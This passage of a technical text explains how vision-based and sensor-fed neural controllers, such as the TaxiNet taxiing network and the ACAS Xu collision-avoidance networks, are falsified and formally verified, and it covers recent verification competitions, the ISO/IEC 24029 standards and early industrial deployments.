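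$$\square_{[10,30]}\,(\lvert e(t)\rvert \le 1.5).$$

The aircraft may start away from the line, but from 10 seconds onward it must stay within 1.5 m. A program can give each run a score,

$$\rho = \min_{10 \le t \le 30}\,(1.5 - \lvert e(t)\rvert).$$

| Time | Distance from the line | 1.5 m minus distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 4.0 m | Does not count yet |
| 10 s | 1.2 m | 0.3 m |
| 18 s | 1.9 m (peak) | −0.4 m |
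| 30 s | 0.3 m | 1.2 m |

This run scores −0.4, a failure by 0.4 m. A run with a peak of 1.4 m would score 0.1 and pass narrowly. The score depends only on the worst moment, so an aircraft that is 1.9 m off for an instant gets the same score as one that is 1.9 m off for 15 seconds.

A requirement for a camera fault needs more detail. Say the camera delivers no new image for two seconds, starting at a time $t_d$ between 10 and 20 seconds. The aircraft may stray up to 2.5 m during the dropout and for five seconds after it, and must then be back within 1.5 m:

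$$\square_{[10,t_d]}(\lvert e\rvert \le 1.5)\;\wedge\;\square_{[t_d,\,t_d+7]}(\lvert e\rvert \le 2.5)\;\wedge\;\square_{[t_d+7,\,30]}(\lvert e\rvert \le 1.5).$$

The sign $\wedge$ means "and". The score of the whole formula is the lowest score of its parts. If the dropout starts at 15 seconds, a peak of 2.2 m at 18 seconds is acceptable, but a distance of 1.6 m at 25 seconds gives a score of −0.1.

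*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) models a taxiing aircraft with a wheelbase of 5 m that rolls at 5 m/s. If its steering stays at 5° throughout the two-second dropout, the aircraft turns by about 5° per second. An aircraft that started on the line and parallel to it ends up 0.87 m to the side, pointing 10° away from the line.

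The requirement must also specify what the network receives during a dropout. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested black and frozen images on camera-guided robot arms. In simulation, the arms completed fewer tasks with a frozen image than with a black one, and their joints exceeded the speed limits far more often. With a frozen image from the wrist camera, the commands were almost normal for the first 20 steps, but by steps 50 to 79 their direction was almost unrelated to that of the normal commands. A short dropout test could therefore make a frozen image look harmless.

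### How falsification works

Falsification is a search for conditions under which a system breaks its requirement. For the taxiing aircraft it goes like this:

1. The tester lists the conditions that may vary, such as the time of day and the starting position, and gives each a range.
2. A program picks one value for each condition.
3. A simulator runs the whole loop. It draws the camera image, the network makes its estimates, the rule steers, and the aircraft moves.
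4. The program computes the score from the aircraft's true path.
5. It uses the scores so far to pick conditions that are likely to score lower, and runs the simulator again.
6. It records every run with a negative score and stops when it has used up its budget of runs.

A plain pass or fail would give the fifth step little information for choosing the next conditions to test. If the aircraft scores 0.6 at ten in the morning and 0.1 at eight, both runs pass, but the lower score at eight is a reason to try seven. One common method, cross-entropy sampling, draws a batch of conditions at random, keeps those with the lowest scores, and draws the next batch mostly from conditions close to those.

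### The VerifAI study

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of TaxiNet using VerifAI, a falsification toolkit, and the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the system without describing its training images, so that they would not know in advance where to look for gaps. They later trained their own copy and repeated the experiments, and the figures below come from that copy.

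Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. The aircraft could start up to 8 m to either side, up to 2,000 m down the runway and at an angle of up to 30°. The time of day ranged from 6 am to 6 pm, with six types of cloud and varying rain. Each run lasted 30 seconds, and the aircraft had 10 seconds to reach the line. Fremont and colleagues wrote the requirement, including the 10-second allowance, in metric temporal logic, a close relative of signal temporal logic, as $\lozenge_{[0,10]}\square(\lvert e\rvert \le 1.5)$. This gives the same score as the first formula above, despite looking different.

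The failures were easy to find. In more than 4,000 runs with randomly drawn conditions, the aircraft met the requirement in only 55.2% and left the runway in 9.1%. Plotting the scores against each condition revealed several causes:

- **Dim light.** The aircraft consistently failed to follow the line in the early morning.
- **A crossing runway.** About 1,450 m down the runway, an intersection hides the centreline and edge markings. Aircraft that started near it veered off the runway, with scores around −30 m.
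- **The aircraft's own shadow.** On clear afternoons the shadow moves across the image, and the scores rose and fell with it. When the researchers turned off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

They also repeated the failed runs with the true position and angle in place of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so the steering rule did not cause the failures.

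*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) later found another cause of failure by mapping the starting states from which the aircraft leaves the runway. In some runs, the network mistook a painted marking for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. After the researchers covered the marking in the image with a patch, the aircraft stayed on course.

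Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network on new sets of images, each as large as the original one.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions from the search ranges | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions from the same ranges | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images from the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

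Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. The extra images from the intersection improved the network's performance there, but the aircraft still typically strayed by several metres, and the network became worse on the rest of the runway. The researchers also continued training the network in the second row with 20% more images. General images raised its success rate from 82% to 85%, but images of the intersection alone lowered it to 73%. Developers who fix failures one at a time therefore have to rerun the whole test after each fix.

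The improvement is large, but the retrained networks were tested on the same simulated runway and in the same ranges of conditions as in their training images, so the results don't show how they would perform at another airport. Fremont and colleagues call a failure rate of 14% clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and say that TaxiNet is a prototype that nobody intends to deploy.

The study also included a guided search, although random runs had already exposed these problems. After about 1,200 runs with the network in the second row, cross-entropy sampling placed about 79% of starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 m. This stretch is a tenth of the runway and includes the intersection, whose location had not been given to the search.

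### From measured errors to a probability

A search produces examples of failure. Păsăreanu and colleagues wanted a probability, and got one without simulating any images:

1. They divided the distance from the centreline into five bands of 3.2 m and the aircraft's angle into three: left, straight and right.
2. They sorted Boeing's 11,108 images by true band and counted how often the network's estimate fell into each band.
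3. They used these shares as probabilities in a simple model in which the aircraft turns left, turns right or goes straight at each step, depending on the estimates.
4. A program called PRISM then calculated the probability that the aircraft gets more than 8 m from the line, or turns more than 35° away from it, within a given number of steps.

| True position | Estimate in the correct band | Estimate in the centre band |
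|---|---|---|
| Far left (4.8 to 8 m) | 25% | 38% |
| Near left (1.6 to 4.8 m) | 37% | 63% |
| Centre | 84% | 84% |
| Near right | 66% | 34% |
| Far right | 36% | 24% |

The network is most accurate in the centre, where errors matter least, and poor near the edges. It also recognises a left-pointing aircraft in 95.7% of images but a right-pointing one in only 51.6%, perhaps because of where the camera is mounted.

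The published shares make it possible to work out one step by hand. An aircraft that is far right and pointing right leaves the permitted range at the next step unless the controller turns it left. When the network places the aircraft in the centre (24% of images), an angle estimate of either "straight" (37.7%) or "left" (10.7%) prevents the turn. When it correctly places the aircraft on the right (76%), only "left" does. The probability of failure in that step is

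$$0.24 \times (0.377 + 0.107) + 0.76 \times 0.107 \approx 0.20.$$

For an aircraft that is far left and pointing left, the same calculation gives $0.382 \times 0.043 \approx 0.016$. The right edge is about twelve times as dangerous as the left, a difference that is not visible in the mean error of 1.185 m.

The calculation depends on strong assumptions. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are a representative sample and that the mix of conditions never changes. Their model also treats errors in position and angle as independent of each other, and it draws new errors at every step regardless of earlier ones, although a real shadow or dirty lens can spoil many images in a row.

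One safeguard checks the network's internal values and rejects suspicious images. In testing, it accepted 82.1% of the images, and the mean position error on those fell to 1.07 m. After a rejection the system takes another picture, and after ten rejections in a row it gives up. If rejections were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be about 3 in 100 million ($0.179^{10}$), but mud on the lens could cause it every time.

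Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, sorted Boeing's images into bright and dark ones instead of using a single mix of conditions. The network put the aircraft's angle in the correct band in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. The table gives the worst-case probability that the aircraft leaves the permitted range within 40 steps, given at least a 90% probability that it starts in the centre band, pointing straight.

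| Light | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure applies to an aircraft taxiing in light that changes at random from one step to the next. It overstates the danger in good light tenfold and understates it in the dark. Watson and colleagues advise taking all these probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the model is so coarse, but the gap between bright and dark is too wide to come from the model alone.

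Sorting by light helps only with conditions someone anticipated. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) give each error rate a range instead of a single value. They then collect data in a new environment and calculate how likely the error rates there are to fall within those ranges. If that is unlikely, the old safety figure no longer applies. They tested this on two simulated tasks, neither of which was taxiing.

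### Camera faults in recent work

Bad light and shadows can mislead a network even when the camera works. To test a fault in the image itself, *SAVER* added random noise to every pixel of the small images fed to a version of TaxiNet. The aircraft started 5 m from the line at an angle of 10° and taxied 100 m. Its probability of getting within 1 m of the line was below 90%.

Cameras can have many faults besides noise. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts sensor faults into hardware faults such as a cracked lens, dirt and other environmental effects, poor calibration, software faults such as a half-transmitted image, and combinations of these. Its toolkit adds faults to camera images at stated severities and records the random numbers it used, so another laboratory can recreate every faulty image. The published examples use recorded drives, where a wrong steering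 command doesn't affect the images that follow. A closed-loop test would have to add the same faults to images from a simulator while the vehicle is moving.

An aircraft that can detect when its estimate is unreliable could stop or switch to another sensor. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (Prince, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier camera systems for taxiing, including TaxiNet, give an estimate without any measure of its uncertainty. The system it presents compares the camera image with an airport map and gives a position together with a region that should contain the true position, say, 90% of the time. In 60 simulated test runs, its median sideways error was 0.07 m, and the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 4.5 percentage points on average. A fallback rule could, for example, stop the aircraft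 when the region extends more than 1.5 m from the centreline.

### What a search can miss

The main objection to falsification is that finding no failures doesn't prove there are none. A failure may occur under conditions between those tested, or the simulator may not reproduce it.

Coverage measures address the first problem by counting which combinations of conditions the tests have reached. If each of the five continuous conditions in the VerifAI study is divided into ten bands, they form 600,000 combinations with the six cloud types, and 4,000 runs can reach at most 0.7% of them. Covering every combination of two conditions is more realistic. For example, time of day and distance along the runway form 100 pairs of bands, with about 40 of the 4,000 runs in each. The shadow failure needs only a clear sky and a certain time of day, so a test of all pairs would probably find it, but such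 a test could miss a failure that needs four conditions at once.

He and Schumann used another kind of coverage. They plotted the camera positions for a set of training images and found that all the drives began at one end of the runway, so an aircraft that entered halfway along would start from a view that the set did not contain. Their search also concentrates its runs near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, which saves time because each simulated taxi run takes about three minutes.

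In one case, Akinwande and colleagues could check how much a search had missed. They divided the starting distances and speeds of a simulated braking car into 10,000 cells. Sampling found failures in 3,464 cells, and a mathematical proof showed that no condition in the other 6,536 leads to failure, so the search had missed no failing cell. However, the problem had only two starting quantities, and the proof applies to a learned model of the camera with no guaranteed relation to a real one. The runs in a guided search are also not independent random draws, so they can't support a declared level like the one from 59 runs, let alone the failure rates in safety standards.

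Greater test coverage cannot reveal a fault that the simulator leaves out. Such a fault is easy to miss. The shadow failure, for example, disappeared when the researchers switched off one rendering option. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that such differences between simulation and reality can change the result of an individual test. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, argues that a simulator need not copy the world exactly, and separates the difference between the two environments from the difference in the controller's performance. A simulator with unrealistic clouds may be good enough if the aircraft steers the same way under real ones, but only tests on real equipment can establish whether it does.

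The relative severity of faults may carry over from simulation to hardware even when success rates do not, as in the robot arm tests by Suh and colleagues. With a black image from the fixed camera, one model succeeded in 28.9% of simulated attempts and nine of ten attempts on a real arm. With a frozen image, it succeeded in fewer than 10% of simulated attempts and five of ten real ones. The frozen image was worse in both settings, but the success rates were much higher on the real arm. The tasks differed, and ten attempts are few.

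For a taxiing aircraft, a track test could use a closed runway and software that blocks the camera for two seconds at a chosen moment. The testers should include conditions that passed in simulation as well as ones that failed, because only the conditions that passed can reveal a fault that the simulator lacks. They also need a safety pilot who takes over at, say, 3 m from the line, so that the real aircraft doesn't repeat a failure as severe as a score of −30 m.

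## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: proving behaviour under sensor error

For a small network with few inputs, a program can sometimes go further than a search like the one on TaxiNet by proving that every input in a given range leads to an acceptable output. A common test case is a set of experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Their inputs come from sensors, so a proof about a range of inputs can also cover a range of sensor error.

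### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and advises its own aircraft whether to turn. Its developers stored this advice in a lookup table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the table's size as more than 2 GB, which is a concern for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce it. Together, the networks take up less than 3 MB.

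Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds).

Each network outputs five scores, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. The options are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5° per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3° per second. Each network has a total of 300 rectified linear units (ReLUs) in six layers. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise, so $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, where $z$ is the sum.

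Engineers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered such tests insufficient for a network and wrote down ten properties to prove instead. Two of them are:

- **Distant intruder.** The intruder is at least 55,948 feet (17 km) away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at 1,145 or more. The score for "clear of conflict" must then be at most 1,500.
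- **Head-on approach.** The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 3.4° of straight ahead, and flies almost directly towards the aircraft. Both fly at more than 950 feet per second. "Clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

A proof of the head-on property shows that the network recommends a turn, but not that the turn prevents a collision. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover 1,800 feet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways.

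### From a range of error to a proof problem

Suppose the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 50 feet. If the head-on property has to hold for all true distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, the proof must cover all readings from 1,450 to 1,850 feet. The published property covers readings from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, so with this sensor it guarantees the advice only for true distances from 1,550 to 1,750 feet. The other four inputs need similar margins.

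With a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$ for each reading, the program looks for a counterexample, meaning readings $x_m$ that satisfy

$$l_i \le x_{m,i} \le u_i, \qquad y = N(x_m), \qquad y_{\text{clear}} \le y_j \text{ for every other advice } j,$$

where $N$ is the network and $y$ its scores. If the program finds such readings, the tester can feed them to the network and see the wrong advice. If it proves that there are none, the property holds for every reading within the limits. The 59 runs for the gas pressure controller supported a claim about 95% of days, but a proof has no exceptions within its limits, even for errors chosen by an attacker.

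### A network small enough to check by hand

A network with one input $x$ and two ReLUs shows how such a proof works:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x - 1), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad u = h_1 - h_2.$$

The true value is 1.0 and the sensor can be off by up to 0.1, so its reading $x$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The command $u$ must stay within ±0.2.

Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range and calculates with the two ends. The lowest possible $u$ is the lowest $h_1$ minus the highest $h_2$, and the highest possible $u$ is the highest $h_1$ minus the lowest $h_2$.

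| Range of $x$ | Range of $h_1$ | Range of $h_2$ | Bounds on $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.1 | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.0 | −0.2 to 0.1 |
| 1.0 to 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.1 | −0.1 to 0.2 |

Over the whole range, the bounds of ±0.3 are too wide to prove the requirement. The true bounds are narrower. Both ReLUs have positive inputs throughout, so $u = (2x - 1) - x = x - 1$, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.3 because it combines $h_1 = 0.8$, which needs $x = 0.9$, with $h_2 = 1.1$, which needs $x = 1.1$.

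Splitting the input at 1.0 is enough to prove the requirement, because the bounds stay within ±0.2 in each half and the two halves cover every possible reading. With $n$ equal pieces, the bounds shrink to $\pm(0.1 + 0.2/n)$.

Splitting takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Splitting each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into ten pieces produces 100,000 boxes. Many programs therefore also use tighter bounds. If a program stores $h_1$ and $h_2$ as the formulas $2x - 1$ and $x$, it can subtract them to get $x - 1$ without any splitting.

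This is easy here because both ReLUs stay on. If $x$ ranged from 0.4 to 0.6, then $2x - 1$ would range from −0.2 to 0.2, and $h_1$ could be on or off. The program would have to treat these as two cases or enclose both between straight lines. A network with 300 ReLUs could have up to $2^{300}$ cases, a number with 91 digits.

### The first Reluplex results

Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex to avoid most of these cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows values that don't fit the ReLU function. It then corrects these mismatches one by one, and splits a ReLU into separate "on" and "off" cases only if it has had to correct that ReLU five times. Each split narrows the ranges of other ReLUs. After the program had split about a tenth of them, all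 the others often had only one possible state left.

Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems, each in 93 seconds or less, while the best general-purpose solver finished three within the four-hour limit. Reluplex took much longer to check the ten properties.

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant intruder: score for "clear" at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
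| Distant intruder: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Head-on approach: advice is not "clear" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Slower intruder straight ahead, flying away: advice is not "clear" | 42 | Proved for all | 3 hours |
| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear" or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
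| Four other properties | 1 each | Proved | 5 to 50 hours each |

The two violations had different causes. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so a network that has just recommended a turn may keep recommending one when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable, which means the property was too strict. The violation after a weak left turn was a real error, because the network's advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. A proof applies only to the exact numbers inside a network, so retraining means repeating every proof for that network.

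Katz and colleagues also tested whether small input errors could change the advice. They picked five arbitrary inputs to one network and looked for different advice within $\delta$ of each. For three inputs, the advice stayed the same up to $\delta = 0.1$, the largest value they tried. For the other two, it changed between 0.025 and 0.05. Each test applied the same $\delta$ to distance, angles and speeds, whereas a specification for real sensors would set a separate limit for each.

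### The 2026 verification competition

Proofs that took Reluplex hours now take less than two minutes, partly because newer programs run on computers with graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 186 ACAS Xu cases with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three programs, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all of them, finding that the properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

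The 47 violations are not necessarily all dangerous errors, because the competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks, including some that Katz and colleagues had deliberately excluded. For example, they did not apply the head-on property to three networks that handle cases with no previous turn and at least 60 seconds left before vertical separation is lost. In those cases, "clear of conflict" can be sensible advice even if the intruder is straight ahead.

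The competition has grown quickly. In 2025 it had eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026 it had 13 programs and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 cases. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of these cases (94%). The table shows some of the benchmarks, with network size given as the number of adjustable parameters.

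| Benchmark | Parameters | Cases | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | All solved, by three programs |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 80 | All solved, by two programs; the next best solved 9 |
| Steering of a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 60 | All solved, by nine programs |
| Power flow in an electricity grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 68 solved |
| Recognition of small images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 solved |

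The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the network's size. The taxiing benchmark is far larger than the quadrotor one, yet many more programs solved it. The taxiing benchmark joins a steering network to a second network that generates camera images from four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The proof therefore covers only these four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, but it applies only to images that the second network can generate.

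Verification programs can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, whose developer blames a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, had none and came second overall. In the long term, the organisers want to require each program to produce a proof that other software can check.

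### From one decision to the closed loop

A proof about one decision does not show where a series of decisions leads. Reachability analysis follows the whole closed loop. Instead of simulating one run, it calculates a set that contains every state the plant could be in:

1. The tester defines the set of possible starting states.
2. A program bounds the network's commands for all states in the set, including any sensor error.
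3. It uses a model of the plant to calculate a set that contains every possible next state.
4. It checks this set against the requirement and repeats the calculation for the next step.

If none of the sets contains a forbidden state, the requirement holds for every step covered. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated set may be larger than the true one. The tester then needs tighter bounds or a simulated run that breaks the requirement.

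The sets can grow quickly. Suppose the small network above holds a quantity $x$ at a setpoint of 1, and each command changes it by $x_{k+1} = x_k - 0.5\,u_k$. Since $u = x - 1$, the distance from the setpoint halves at every step.

| Step | True range of $x$ | Range from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 ± 0.1 | 1 ± 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 ± 0.05 | 1 ± 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 ± 0.025 | 1 ± 0.625 |

The plant settles, but the calculated range grows 2.5-fold at each step because interval arithmetic treats $x$ and $u$ as unrelated. It therefore includes cases in which $x$ is too high and the controller raises it further. Programs for closed-loop proofs avoid much of this growth by tracking how the command depends on the state.

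A sensor error of up to 0.05 can add as much as 0.025 to the distance from the setpoint at every step. The true range then shrinks from ±0.1 to ±0.075, then to ±0.0625, and approaches ±0.05. No smaller bound on the final error is possible, because a constant sensor bias of 0.05 holds the plant 0.05 away from the setpoint, just as the biased thermometer held the tank at 58 °C.

### Collision avoidance in a closed loop

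*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes closed-loop tests of VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. VerticalCAS has nine networks with 100 ReLUs each and gives new advice every second. The aircraft starts the test descending, 129 to 133 feet above the intruder's altitude. For the next ten seconds, it must stay more than 100 feet above or below the intruder.

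The pilot can follow the advice with different accelerations. The programs covered two cases: the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder.

| Initial rate of descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 feet per second | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 feet per second | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 feet per second | Violated | Violated |
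| 28.5 feet per second | Violated | Violated |

Two programs, CORA and CROWN-Reach, agreed on all eight results and needed less than 0.4 seconds for each.

The networks could not have prevented every violation at the two highest descent rates, because even the strongest climb in the model, an acceleration of a third of gravity, is too weak to meet the requirement from every starting altitude. An aircraft that starts 133 feet above the intruder, descending at 28.5 feet per second, and immediately pulls up this strongly is 110 feet above it after one second and 97 feet after two. At 25.5 feet per second, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above is at 99.5 feet after two seconds. The result at 22.5 feet per second is more useful because it shows that safety at that rate can depend on how strongly the pilot responds.

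A near mid-air collision means less than 100 feet of vertical and less than 500 feet of horizontal separation. The test checks only vertical separation, and only from 25 to 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. A violation of the requirement is therefore not a near-collision, and a proof does not cover the most dangerous part of the encounter. The networks also receive the exact altitude at every step, so the results do not cover sensor error.

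### Other closed-loop results

VerticalCAS is one of 12 benchmarks in the 2026 competition for closed-loop proofs, in which four programs took part. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues found that the set of solved cases was essentially unchanged.

| Plant | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance from another | 50 | Proved by all four programs, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
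| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 50 | Proved by CORA in 33 seconds and by CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Robot driving around an obstacle | 30 | Proved by CORA in 412 seconds, or in 2.3 seconds after special training |
| Cart-pole coming to rest | 500 | Proved by CORA only for a smaller range of starting states |
| Spacecraft approaching another | 40 | Unsolved |

A third program, JuliaReach, could prove the quadrotor's behaviour only for a range of starting positions and speeds a hundred times narrower. The cart-pole is hard because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and each step can widen the bounds. The spacecraft's permitted speed depends nonlinearly on its distance from the other craft. Its simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated set grew until it was useless.

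Training the robot's network on whole sets of states instead of single points made the proof about 180 times faster, so a designer who wants a proof should plan for it before training the network. The networks in this competition have at most about a thousand ReLUs or similar units, and no controller has more than 12 inputs. A camera-guided controller would be far beyond what these programs can handle unless a simpler model replaced the camera.

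### What a proof covers

A closed-loop proof applies to the model of the plant, and small differences in the model can reverse the result. One benchmark requires a controller to bring a pendulum into a certain range of angles within half a second. Three programs proved that it does, using a model in which the controller takes a reading every 0.05 seconds and holds its command until the next one, as most digital controllers do. The fourth program, immrax, used a model in which the controller responds continuously, and found a violation. The modelled pendulum also has no friction, so neither result strictly applies to a real one.

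The proof also assumes a bound on the sensor error. A proof for distance errors of up to 50 feet does not cover an error of 60 feet, or a sensor that freezes while the intruder approaches, because the error of a frozen reading soon exceeds any such bound. The bound has to come from measurements of the real sensor, and the system needs a way to detect when a fault pushes the error past the bound, such as a second sensor.

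Rounding can break a proved property too. Most proofs treat numbers as exact, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits. An extreme example is a network with a single ReLU:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(x + 100{,}000{,}000), \qquad u = h - 100{,}000{,}000.$$

In exact arithmetic $u = x$, so it is easy to prove that $u$ is at least 0.9 for $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1. But the common 32-bit format can store only every eighth whole number near 100 million, so the computer rounds $h$ to exactly 100,000,000 and outputs 0 for every $x$ in the range. Trained networks rarely contain such large numbers, but much smaller rounding errors can change the advice when two scores are almost equal.

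Verification programs often round too. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They checked the accumulated error regularly but say this does not guarantee correct results. Their 2017 proofs are therefore strong evidence rather than strict mathematical proofs.

Rounding also caused a problem for the competition's organisers. Earlier rules let a counterexample miss the limits by a small tolerance, so two programs could both count as correct when one had proved a property and the other had reported a counterexample to it. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample's inputs to meet the limits exactly. If its outputs missed them by up to 0.0001, the program still got its points, but the result did not count against programs that had proved the property. They accept that a counterexample very close to a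 limit may be valid on one computer and invalid on another. A designer can allow for this by proving a stricter limit, for example ±0.19 instead of ±0.2 if rounding adds at most 0.01.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 standards

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC cover such assessments in their 24029 series on neural network robustness. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, including the proofs described above. Part 3 covers statistical methods. ISO and IEC issued it as a draft in December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025) and list the vote on it as closed in April 2026.

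According to the draft, statistical methods can explore a wider range of conditions, while formal methods can show that a network keeps its performance when conditions vary locally. Both need a description of where the network will be used and the likely perturbations. For ACAS Xu, this description would include the error limits of each sensor.

The draft of Part 3 requires developers to choose measures of robustness at the start of a project. They must also set and justify thresholds, during development at the latest. In testing, they must examine each perturbation separately where possible, and then meaningful combinations. A developer of ACAS Xu would test errors in distance and direction separately and then together, because the network might tolerate either error alone but not both together.

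The draft also addresses rounding by recommending a check that a network still meets its thresholds when a developer moves it to hardware with different arithmetic. The check must consider the effect on each operation and any change in the order of calculations, and the draft refers to Part 2 for details. Moving a network whose proof uses exact or 64-bit arithmetic to a 32-bit aircraft computer would be a reason for such a check.

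Once the network is in use, its operators must regularly collect representative data and use it to test the network against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. If the network keeps learning, they must test each update on both the old and new data. This should show whether the network has lost an earlier ability, as the gas pressure controller lost its response to a surge in demand.

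## Cooling systems and a chemical plant: faulty data in daily operation

Under the ISO/IEC draft, operators should keep testing a network after it enters service, as sensors age and technicians replace parts of the plant. Two industrial deployments illustrate the faults they will meet. In one, a learned controller ran the cooling of large buildings at two sites, in tests of about three months at each. In the other, a learned controller has controlled two valves on a distillation column in Japan since 2022.

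### Chiller plants at two sites

A chiller plant cools water, pumps it through buildings and releases the heat outdoors. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe live tests that DeepMind, Google and Trane, a building management systems supplier, ran at two of these plants. One served several university buildings, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

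The controller, BCOOLER, did not move valves itself. Every five minutes it set up to 12 values, such as each chiller's water temperature and the number of pumps in use, and conventional controllers in the equipment worked to reach them. It chose the values like this:

1. A program generated up to 100,000 combinations that respected 59 limits on the commands.
2. Ten neural networks, trained from different random starts, predicted each combination's energy use over the next 15 minutes. They also predicted the highest or lowest values of measurements that were subject to 24 further limits.
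3. The program discarded a combination if a predicted measurement, made worse by one standard deviation of the ten predictions, broke a limit.
4. It picked the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In 5% of decisions it tried a promising but uncertain combination to collect new data.

Suppose the supply water may not exceed 45 °F (7.2 °C). If the networks predict a mean of 44.7 °F with a standard deviation of 0.4 °F, the program discards the combination because the sum, 45.1 °F, is over the limit. This method guarantees that commands stay within their limits, but it keeps the measurements within their limits only if the predictions are right.

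The baseline was Trane's rule-based controller, which engineers had tuned before the tests. The two controllers ran on alternate days. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the 13% saving to the mixed-use complex and the 9% saving to the university, and calls the evidence "two live field experiments rather than a broad durable rollout". The savings were smaller in warm weather and at high load, and neither test lasted a full year.

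### The distillation column at ENEOS Materials

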